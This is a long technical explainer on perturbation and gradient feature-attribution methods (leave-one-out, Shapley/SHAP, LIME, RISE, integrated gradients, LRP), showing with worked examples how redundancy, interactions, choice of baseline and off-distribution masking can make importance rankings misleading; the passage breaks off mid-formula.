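# Limits of Perturbation-Based Explanations: Why Feature-Importance Rankings Can Misreport What a Model Uses

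## What do perturbation and gradient explanations measure?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its importance to that output. The parts, or features, may be the words of a review, the patches of a photograph or the columns of a loan application. Sorting the numbers produces a ranking, and in practice people mostly read the ranking. A doctor looks for the symptoms behind a suggested diagnosis, and a developer looks for the region of a photo behind a wrong label. By law, lenders in the United States who refuse credit must list their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's proposal to select those reasons by attribution.

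Two families of methods produce such numbers. Perturbation methods change parts of the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods compute derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change as each input value changes. They do this with a backward pass through the network, the procedure also used in training. Both families return a list of numbers in the same format. These numbers measure roughly the same quantity for linear models but different quantities for most other models, and the formulas show why.

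### Scores, features and replacement values

To explain a model, we treat it as a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns a single number, the score. A classifier returns one number per class, so the user picks a class, usually the one the model predicted, and uses its probability or its logit (the raw value from which the network computes the probability) as the score. An attribution is a list of importance values φᵢ, one for each feature i.

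The features in the list need not be the model's inputs. A text classifier may work on embeddings, long vectors that represent words but that a reader can't interpret. The explanations in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore score the presence or absence of whole words, or of "super-pixels" (contiguous patches of similar pixels), whatever inputs the model uses.

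Most of the methods also need some notion of a feature's absence. When people attribute an outcome to a cause, they compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Few models accept an input with a missing feature, so "removing" a feature usually means overwriting it with a replacement value: a black or grey patch, a zero, the feature's average, or a value from another example. An input in which every feature has its replacement value is called the baseline.

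Let v(S) denote the score when the features in a set S keep their original values and all the others take their replacement values. Then v(all) is the original score f(x), and v(none) is the baseline score. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 published methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to record (such as its prediction or its error), and how to summarize the results as an importance for each feature. The four perturbation methods below all record the prediction, so they can differ only in how they remove features or summarize the results.

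### Perturbation methods

The simplest of them is leave-one-out, the drop in the score when one feature alone disappears:

φᵢ = v(all) − v(all except i)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a procedure now called occlusion. On a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label.

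Leave-one-out tests each feature against a single background, the one in which everything else is present. The **Shapley value** uses every background. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game; here the players are features and the payoff is the score. Start from the baseline, restore the features one by one in a random order, note how much the score rises when feature i goes in, and average that rise over all d! orders. Many orders share the same set S of earlier arrivals, so the average reduces to a weighted sum over the sets S that do not contain i, where s is the number of features in S:

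φᵢ = Σ over S of ( s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The leave-one-out value is the term in which i is added last. The rises along any one order add up to v(all) − v(none), so their averages, the Shapley values, do too. Completeness is the property that attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score.

SHAP is the Shapley value with v(S) defined as the expected score given the observed values of the features in S. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The expectation depends on how the features vary together, which is hard to estimate, so they offered two shortcuts. If one assumes that the features are independent, one can fill in the missing features with values from other examples. If one also assumes that the model is linear, one can fill them in with averages. They also proved that, among all explanations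 that are a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values match the score exactly, give nothing to absent features, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. This theorem takes v as given, so it leaves open what a feature's absence means, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

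LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near the input in question. The procedure draws random subsets of the features, builds the altered input for each subset, queries the model, and fits a linear function g(z) = Σ wᵢzᵢ to the answers, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. The fit minimises

Σ over z of π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

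where f(z) is the model's score on the altered input. D is a distance and σ a width, so altered inputs far from the original count for little. Ω penalises complexity; in the original implementation it simply caps the number of non-zero weights. The weights wᵢ are the attributions.

Lundberg and Lee found that the same regression, without the penalty and with a different weighting, returns the Shapley values exactly. The required weight for an altered input that keeps s features is (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ), where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. This weighting is symmetric, so inputs with almost everything removed count as much as inputs with almost everything intact, whereas LIME's weighting favours the nearly intact ones. If both methods used the same altered inputs and had no limit on the number of feature weights, they would differ only in how much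 each input counts.

RISE works with random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply an image by a mask m that dims some regions to black, and define the importance of a pixel as the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

φᵢ = average of f(x ⊙ m) over masks m with mᵢ = 1

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. RISE makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a coarse random grid and shifting it by a random offset. It uses coarse grids because switching off isolated pixels can make the score jump erratically, and because the number of possible pixel-level masks is extremely large. RISE does not subtract the score with the pixel hidden, so each pixel's value includes credit that belongs to other pixels, and even a pixel that lowers the class score can get a positive value.

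### Gradient methods

The plain gradient, or saliency map, comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear score, a weighted sum of pixels, in which the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score. Hence

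φᵢ = | ∂f/∂xᵢ | at x

A large value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot. For colour images, each pixel's value was the largest among its three channels.

Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues proposed it in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), where they describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It predicts the effect of removal using only information from near x, by extending the tangent at x to zero.

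**Integrated gradients** replace that single derivative with an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a baseline r to the input x and average the derivative along it:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α(x − r) ) dα

The 2017 paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images and an embedding of zeros for text. Completeness follows from the chain rule. The score changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum over features of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both f(x) − f(r) and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. The paper also argued that certain axioms single out the straight line among all possible paths, but later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated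 Gradients Attribution Method*, recount these counterexamples and give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a stated class of methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a different route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to decompose a classifier's decision into contributions from single pixels. The procedure places the whole score on the output neuron and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its share Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

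Rᵢ = Σ over j of ( zᵢⱼ / Σ over k of zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j. If the neuron has a bias (a constant added to its inputs), the bias joins the denominator and absorbs part of the share. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator so that the fraction stays finite. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ε-LRP is gradient times input with one alteration: at each nonlinearity, the ratio of output to input takes the place of the slope. For the ReLU, a very common nonlinearity that passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, ratio and slope are equal. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP and gradient times input therefore coincide.

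Perturbation methods need only the ability to submit altered inputs and read the score, so they work on a commercial service or on an ensemble of decision trees that has no useful derivatives. However, they have to run the model many times. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients need derivatives, which in practice means having the weights and running a backward pass. LRP also needs the network's internal activations and a propagation rule for every type of layer.

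The two families are mathematically closer than this difference in access suggests, because some of their methods differ only in where they sample the model's slope. Ancona and colleagues observe that leave-one-out with a zero replacement equals xᵢ times the average derivative with respect to feature i as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline average the same derivative while all the features move together. Gradient times input uses the derivative only at the actual input, where both paths end.

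### A model on which the methods agree

For example, the function f = 2a + b − 3c gives a score of 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 at the input a = 3, b = 4, c = 1. The replacement value for every feature is zero, so the baseline score is 0.

Removing a leaves a score of 1, a drop of 6. Removing b leaves 3, a drop of 4. Removing c raises the score to 10, a drop of −3. Shapley values average each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be restored. In the order c, a, b, the score goes from 0 to −3, 3 and then 7, so the steps are −3 for c, 6 for a and 4 for b. Each feature's step is the same in every other order, so the averages are the same too. The derivatives are 2, 1 and −3 everywhere, so gradient times input and integrated gradients also give 6, 4 and −3. LRP splits the score of 7 into the same three values. LIME's linear surrogate fits the scores of the altered inputs exactly, however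 those inputs are weighted.

| Method | Access | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | outputs | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value | outputs | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| LIME, no limit on weights | outputs | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | outputs | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | derivatives | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | derivatives | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | derivatives | 6 | 4 | −3 |
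| LRP | weights and activations | 6 | 4 | −3 |

RISE produces the same order but gives c a positive value, even though c lowers the score. The plain gradient puts c first because it does not account for how large each feature is.

Ancona and colleagues prove the general version for leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and ε-LRP, all with zero baselines. These methods coincide on a linear model, and the attributions of any group of features add up to the drop in the score when the whole group is removed. This additivity holds for groups of every size only on linear models. They also found the methods equivalent on a very shallow network trained to classify film reviews. This suggests that each word contributed to the network's output regardless of its context.

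The methods no longer agree on even a simple nonlinear function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, at a = 1 and b = 3 with a zero baseline. The score is 1. Integrated gradients assign all of it to a, because a is the smaller value along the entire line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each input, while leave-one-out assigns 1 to each, for a total of twice the score. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their result to the Shapley value is "somewhat subjective".

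Changing the replacement value can change the ranking even when the model is linear. Suppose each feature is replaced with its average in the data, and those averages are a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 1. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, weight times distance from the average, now gives 1, 3 and 0. Feature b now ranks above a, although neither the model nor the input has changed. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients change in the same way if they use these averages as the baseline. Gradient times input stays at 6, 4 and −3 because its formula has a fixed baseline of zero.

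### What "the model uses this feature" can mean

The plain gradient measures **local sensitivity**, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all measure some version of a **removal effect**, which is how much the output changes when the feature's information is removed. The two measures can rank the same features in opposite orders and both be correct, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar in the second investment would add almost ten times as much to the prediction as an extra dollar in the first, so the second ranks higher by local sensitivity. The first ranks higher by removal effect because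 it contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000.

Neither number captures a further meaning, **internal dependence**, in which the computation inside the model draws on the feature whether or not the output shows it. Zeiler and Fergus found an example in a picture of a car. The most active feature map (a grid of detectors for one visual pattern) in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, and its activity fell when the grey square covered the text. The network had therefore registered the text, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel.

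A feature can affect a network's hidden units and still receive zero importance. Suppose one hidden unit computes a + b, another computes b, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always a. Both hidden units depend on b, but every method in this section that separates one feature's contribution from the rest gives b zero. Even LRP, which passes relevance back through the hidden units, assigns b two equal and opposite shares that cancel.

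Sundararajan and colleagues consider this insensitivity to mechanism desirable. They call it implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions. Perturbation methods satisfy it automatically because they use only the network's outputs. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to divide credit for the output. But a method that satisfies it can't tell which of two mechanisms a network contains if both produce the same outputs, so identifying the mechanism requires a different tool.

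### Faithfulness and plausibility

Shanklin and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They argue that this definition is sound but incomplete, because it does not specify which behaviour counts. In the linear example, a ranking that puts c first is faithful as an account of local sensitivity but wrong as an account of removal. Formal criteria for faithfulness have the same ambiguity, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three established criteria can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

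Plausibility is a different property, which many early evaluations measured. It is how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the boxes had an error rate of 46.4 percent. That figure measures how well the maps locate objects, but a network can recognise an object by its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road it is on. An accurate map would highlight the road, but a comparison with a hand-drawn box around the car would count this as an error. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging heatmaps by eye has the same bias, since people favour methods whose pictures match their expectations.

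The error can be serious because an explanation is often most useful when it looks wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header with no bearing on religion. The training data supported this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who expected theological vocabulary might still have blamed the explanation.

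## Why can removing features one at a time give the wrong ranking?

Leave-one-out removes one feature and keeps all the others. The resulting drop is a good measure of importance if the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features, as in the linear example f = 2a + b − 3c. In most models, however, features **interact**, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of others. A drop measured with all the other features present may therefore not hold in other contexts.

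### Two features that do the same job

A function with a ceiling is enough to produce the failure:

f = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c

The input is a = b = c = 1, and zero replaces any removed feature, so the score is 1.3 and the baseline score is 0. Either a or b is enough to bring the first term to its maximum of 1, so the two are **redundant**. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1.3, because the other keeps the first term at 1. Removing c lowers the score to 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives a, b and c scores of 0, 0 and 0.3, and ranks c first.

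The plain gradient gives the same three numbers for a related reason. At the input, a + b equals 2, well past the ceiling, so a small change in a or b does not change the score. This is **saturation**, where the score no longer responds to small changes in features that helped produce it.

Shapley values average the contribution of a over every order in which the features can be added. In half of those orders a arrives before b and raises the score by 1, and in the other half it arrives after b and adds nothing, so the average is 0.5. Integrated gradients also give a value of 0.5 along the straight line from the baseline. All three features increase together from 0 to 1, and a + b reaches the ceiling halfway, so the derivative with respect to a is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second.

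| Method | Where it samples the model | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the input with one feature missing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plain gradient | the input itself | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient × input | the input itself | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | every combination of features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | the line from baseline to input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | random combinations of features | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

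The methods in the first three rows rank c highest, and those in the last three rank it lowest. Both groups include perturbation methods and gradient methods, so access to derivatives does not explain the difference. The methods that give the wrong ranking probe a single point, or vary one feature at a time around it, while the others probe many points. LIME can give either ranking, depending on its width σ. Its weights approach 0, 0 and 0.3 when σ is very small, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 when σ is very large.

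The leave-one-out zeros are correct for single deletions, since deleting a alone loses nothing. But they don't show that the model does not use a, and adding them does not give the loss from deleting both a and b. Deleting both because each has an importance of zero loses 1.0 of the 1.3, more than three times the loss from deleting c. Deleting features in sequence and recomputing after each step exposes the problem, because b's drop rises from 0 to 1 once a is gone. However, this gives all the credit to whichever of the two is deleted last. Shapley values remove this dependence on order by averaging over all the orders.

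Saturation and redundancy often occur together, but they cause errors in different methods. The function min(1, a) is saturated at a = 2 but has no redundant features. Its gradient there is 0, but removing a lowers the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out measures the importance of a correctly. Leave-one-out fails only when another feature keeps the score at its maximum.

The choice of score can also add saturation. Suppose a two-class model has a logit of 10 for its prediction, and one feature contributes 3 of it. Removing the feature multiplies the odds against the prediction by 20, but the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. If the logit were 1, the same removal would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.12. Leave-one-out drops in probability are therefore tiny for very confident predictions, and measuring the drops in logits avoids this source of saturation.

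### Repeated evidence in a text

Text contains a lot of redundancy because people repeat the points they want to make. Suppose a model scores hotel reviews for complaints. It gives 0.7 if a review contains at least one word meaning dirty, and adds 0.1 if it contains "late". The review "Dirty room, dirty sheets, filthy bathroom, late breakfast" scores 0.8.

Deleting any one of the three words for dirt, such as "dirty" or "filthy", leaves the score at 0.8 because the other two remain. Deleting "late" lowers it to 0.7. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "late" first and gives the words for dirt zero importance, so a manager who trusted the ranking would fix the breakfast instead of the dirt. But deleting all three words for dirt together lowers the score to 0.1. Leave-one-out missed this complaint because the guest repeated it. If the review had mentioned dirt only once, that word would have received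 an importance of 0.7.

Shapley values give a better ranking here, with 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.23 for each dirt word and 0.1 for "late". But repetition still affects them, because they divide a fixed credit of 0.7 among all the words that could have produced it. In an angrier review with eight words for dirt, each gets 0.0875, and "late" ranks first again. The eight values still add up to the correct total, but a reader who looks only at the ranking won't see it.

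In this example the redundancy lies in the model, which accepts any one of several words. Features can also be correlated, meaning they tend to occur together in the data, whether or not the model treats them as interchangeable.

### Features that need each other

The opposite case is a product, f = ab, at a = b = 1 with a zero baseline. The score is 1, and removing either feature reduces it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, because it counts the same effect twice. The plain gradient and gradient times input also give 1 each. Shapley values give ½ each, because only the feature added second raises the score and each feature is second in half the orderings. Integrated gradients also give ½ each. For a product of ten features, the leave-one-out values would add up to ten times the score.

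The double counting can change the ranking when another feature is present. For f = ab + 0.8c at a = b = c = 1, leave-one-out gives 1, 1 and 0.8, while Shapley values give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Here it is less obvious which ranking to prefer. If only one feature can be removed, removing a or b lowers the output most, as leave-one-out predicts. But removing both of them, the top two features in the leave-one-out ranking, lowers the output by only 1.0, because b contributes nothing once a is gone. Removing a and c would lower it by the full 1.8.

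### Do Shapley values settle the matter?

Shapley values handle both functions sensibly, and a uniqueness theorem supports them. (*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem is false as stated, and repairs it.) But Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on explanations based on formal logic, have argued since 2023 that the difficulty of computing Shapley values is not their only problem. Their *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began as a check on the SHAP software, using classifiers simple enough for exact calculation. The software's rankings almost never matched the exact ones. Huang and Marques-Silva then found that the exact Shapley values also conflicted with a logical analysis of the same predictions.

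That analysis defines relevance in terms of sufficiency. A set of features S is sufficient for the prediction at x if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction. It is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. The definition comes from the logical study of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to what would explain it. For models whose output is a number, the user has to specify how large a change counts as a different prediction.

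Irrelevance in this sense is a strong condition, because one never needs to hold an irrelevant feature fixed to guarantee the prediction or change it to overturn the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) connects this to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. If such an input alters no more features than necessary, every feature it alters is relevant.

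A very small clash between relevance and Shapley values comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. It has two features, each 0 or 1, and these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, the score is 1, and any other score counts as a different prediction. Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees this score whatever the value of x₂, but holding only x₂ at 1 does not guarantee it. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

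SHAP defines v(S) as the average score over inputs that agree with x on S. If all four inputs are equally likely, then

v(none) = (−½ + 1½ + 1 + 1) / 4 = ¾

v(x₁) = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

v(x₂) = (1½ + 1) / 2 = 1¼

v(both) = 1

With two features there are two orders, so each Shapley value is the mean of two steps:

φ₁ = ½ (1 − ¾) + ½ (1 − 1¼) = ⅛ − ⅛ = 0

φ₂ = ½ (1¼ − ¾) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼ + 0 = ¼

The feature that fixes the output, x₁, gets zero credit, and x₂, which has no bearing on the output, gets all of the credit. x₁ gets zero because its contributions cancel: learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected score if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by the same amount if x₂ is already known to be 1. The credit for x₂ comes entirely from the order in which x₂ is revealed first, because x₂ makes a difference only while x₁ is unknown. Leave-one-out with a zero replacement happens to separate the two features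 correctly, because removing x₂ changes nothing and removing x₁ moves the score from 1 to 1½.

An irrelevant feature can also rank above several relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0. At this input, x₄ is irrelevant because x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 already forces a 0. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the three relevant features get −0.12 each. Its value is positive because the output can only be 1 when x₄ = 1, so learning that x₄ = 1 raises the expected output. The paper proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards.

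These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often the problem arises otherwise. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7 percent of them, some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant one on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature ranked first on at least one input. Counted by input rather than by function, their figures come to about 10 percent and 0.16 percent.

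Ordinary models show the milder form at similar or higher rates. In their study of adversarial examples, Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 inputs to a textbook tree for judging ripeness. For one patient in the meningitis tree, age and region together are enough to determine the prediction, as are age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae (small red spots on the skin) is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −0.14, larger in magnitude than the 0.045 each for region and vomiting. The problem can also occur with continuous outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous function of two real-valued features in which the only relevant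 one scores 0 and the other ½.

### Is the fault in the average or in the definition?

The critics now defend the Shapley formula. In the 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues instead blame v, the function the formula is applied to, and propose a replacement in which v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. In the two-feature example, v is then 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

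They prove that with this v, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so adding a feature never lowers v, whatever the order, and contributions cannot cancel out. But for some kinds of Boolean circuits, exact Shapley values of the averaged score can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the circuit, while computing the new version is NP-hard, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it.

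Scoring features by minimal sufficient sets also discards information. Suppose a model computes f = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c, with features between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" whenever f exceeds 0.5. At a = b = c = 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b}, and the new importance scores are ½, ½ and 0. The ranking is right about a and b, but c scores zero, as would a feature the model doesn't use, even though c added 0.3 to f.

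The choice of v makes a large difference in practice. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the top five features from SHAP with those from their own tool, which checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average similarity ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on iris flower data to 0.00 for an image network on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits most of the datasets but not the iris data. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is better.

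One can also question the definition of relevance. It depends on what guarantees a prediction over every possible input, regardless of how likely those inputs are or how far the score moves, so a single bizarre combination of values can make a feature relevant. Shapley values instead measure how much each feature's value shifted the expected score on the way from the average to the actual output. The critics call a Shapley value "misleading" when it disagrees with relevance, so their conclusion follows partly from their choice of standard.

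Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They reply that no reasonable meaning of "importance" could give zero to the one feature that decides the outcome, and they quote an early defence of Shapley explanations, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This is true only of a feature that never changes v, whichever other features are known. In the two-feature example, x₂ changes v when x₁ is unknown, so it doesn't qualify. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the early literature never formally defined "influence", and their examples show that its technical meaning differs greatly from what a user would assume.

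They also report that a fixed baseline made the problem worse in early experiments. It doesn't help in the two-feature example either. With zeros as replacement values, the Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first.

The constructions therefore show that even an exact Shapley ranking can't be read as a list of the features that settled the prediction, which is often what a patient or a refused borrower wants when they ask "why?" This result is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, because it doesn't show any error in how Shapley values are calculated.

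### What one number per feature leaves out

Replacing v or choosing another weighting still gives one number per feature, which is too few to describe how features combine. Three functions with the same Shapley values illustrate this, each with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero.

| Function | Shapley values | Drop without a | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | ½, ½ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
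| (a + b) / 2 | ½, ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| ab | ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | +1 |

Either feature is enough in the first function, each contributes independently in the second, and both are necessary in the third. Integrated gradients also give each feature ½ in all three cases. Leave-one-out distinguishes the three functions, so it is worth computing alongside a Shapley value even though it ranks features poorly by itself.

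The last column is an interaction score. For features i and j, added to a set S that contains neither, it is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

which is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone. A negative score means that the features overlap, and a positive one that they work better together. In the disputed two-feature example it equals 1 − 1 − 1¼ + ¾ = −½. In size that is twice the Shapley value of x₂, and it warns the reader that the zero for x₁ does not mean x₁ was idle.

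With more than two features, the interaction score depends on S. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets S, with the weight s! (d − s − 2)! / (d − 1)! for a set of s features out of d. The averaging matters when three or more features are redundant. In the hotel review, deleting any two of the dirt words still leaves the model's score at 0.8, so every pair appears to have no interaction when tested only near the full text. The index also includes contexts without the third dirt word, so it gives each pair −0.35.

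Removing a whole group at once is simpler. Deleting all three dirt words lowers the score by 0.7, and we can interpret that drop without a theory of how to divide credit among the words. Finding the group is the hard part. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so in practice people form groups from what they already know, such as synonyms, neighbouring patches of an image, or columns that record the same fact. If the group misses one member, the method can fail completely. For example, deleting "dirty" both times but keeping "filthy" does not change the score.

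## What goes wrong when perturbed inputs look unlike the training data?

The functions in the examples so far treat zero like any other number, so setting a feature to zero removes its contribution and changes nothing else. With image and text models, removing a feature can also add something to the input. A black square placed over part of a photo hides some of the content, but the network can also respond to the square itself. If the training data contained no such squares, the altered photo is an **off-distribution input**, and the change in the score may have little to do with the information under the square.

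### Black patches as evidence

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They divided each photo into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified the result. With half of the patches black, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network labelled one photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A photo covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so that label is reasonable for the altered image, but it doesn't help show which part of the photo made the network predict "flatworm".

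Lost information can't explain all of these errors. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the least salient patches first, which tend to be background, the predictions still changed quickly. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones, judging by their distance in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. If the classifier had only lost information, it should have chosen a similar label, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

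A vision transformer behaved more like this. It converts each image patch into a token and processes the tokens as a set, so Jain and colleagues could delete a token without leaving a black square. The transformer often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and it labeled one version of the flatworm photo as a sea slug. It showed more bias when pixels were blacked out instead, though still less than the ResNet. Jain and colleagues call the problem **missingness bias**, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the marks that removal leaves in the image.

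Missingness bias changes a ranking only if it is uneven. If every black patch lowered the score by the same extra 0.1, every leave-one-out value would be 0.1 too high and the order would stay the same. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, give an example in which the order changes. A convolutional network identified a bird as a ptarmigan with probability 0.44. Replacing a region of background with random values lowered the probability to 0.16, while replacing the bird lowered it only to 0.19, so leave-one-out scores the background higher (0.28) than the bird (0.25). When Yi and colleagues instead filled regions with generated patches that matched their surroundings, changing the background made no notable difference. Most of the earlier drop from replacing the background therefore probably came from the added noise.

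LIME has the same problem because it fits its surrogate to many such outputs. For the ResNet, Jain and colleagues found that LIME explanations computed with different replacement colours agreed barely more than random explanations did.

### Measuring the shift

Missingness bias also affects more recent medical models. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. The model correctly predicted "tumor" for one scan, but the prediction flipped to "healthy" when they blacked out patches irrelevant to the diagnosis and left the tumour visible. A perturbation method that used this output would count the irrelevant patches as evidence for the diagnosis. Masking generally skewed predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches most likely to contain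 the tumour.

To quantify the skew, they compare how often the model predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

missingness bias = Σ over classes k of qₖ × ln( qₖ / pₖ )

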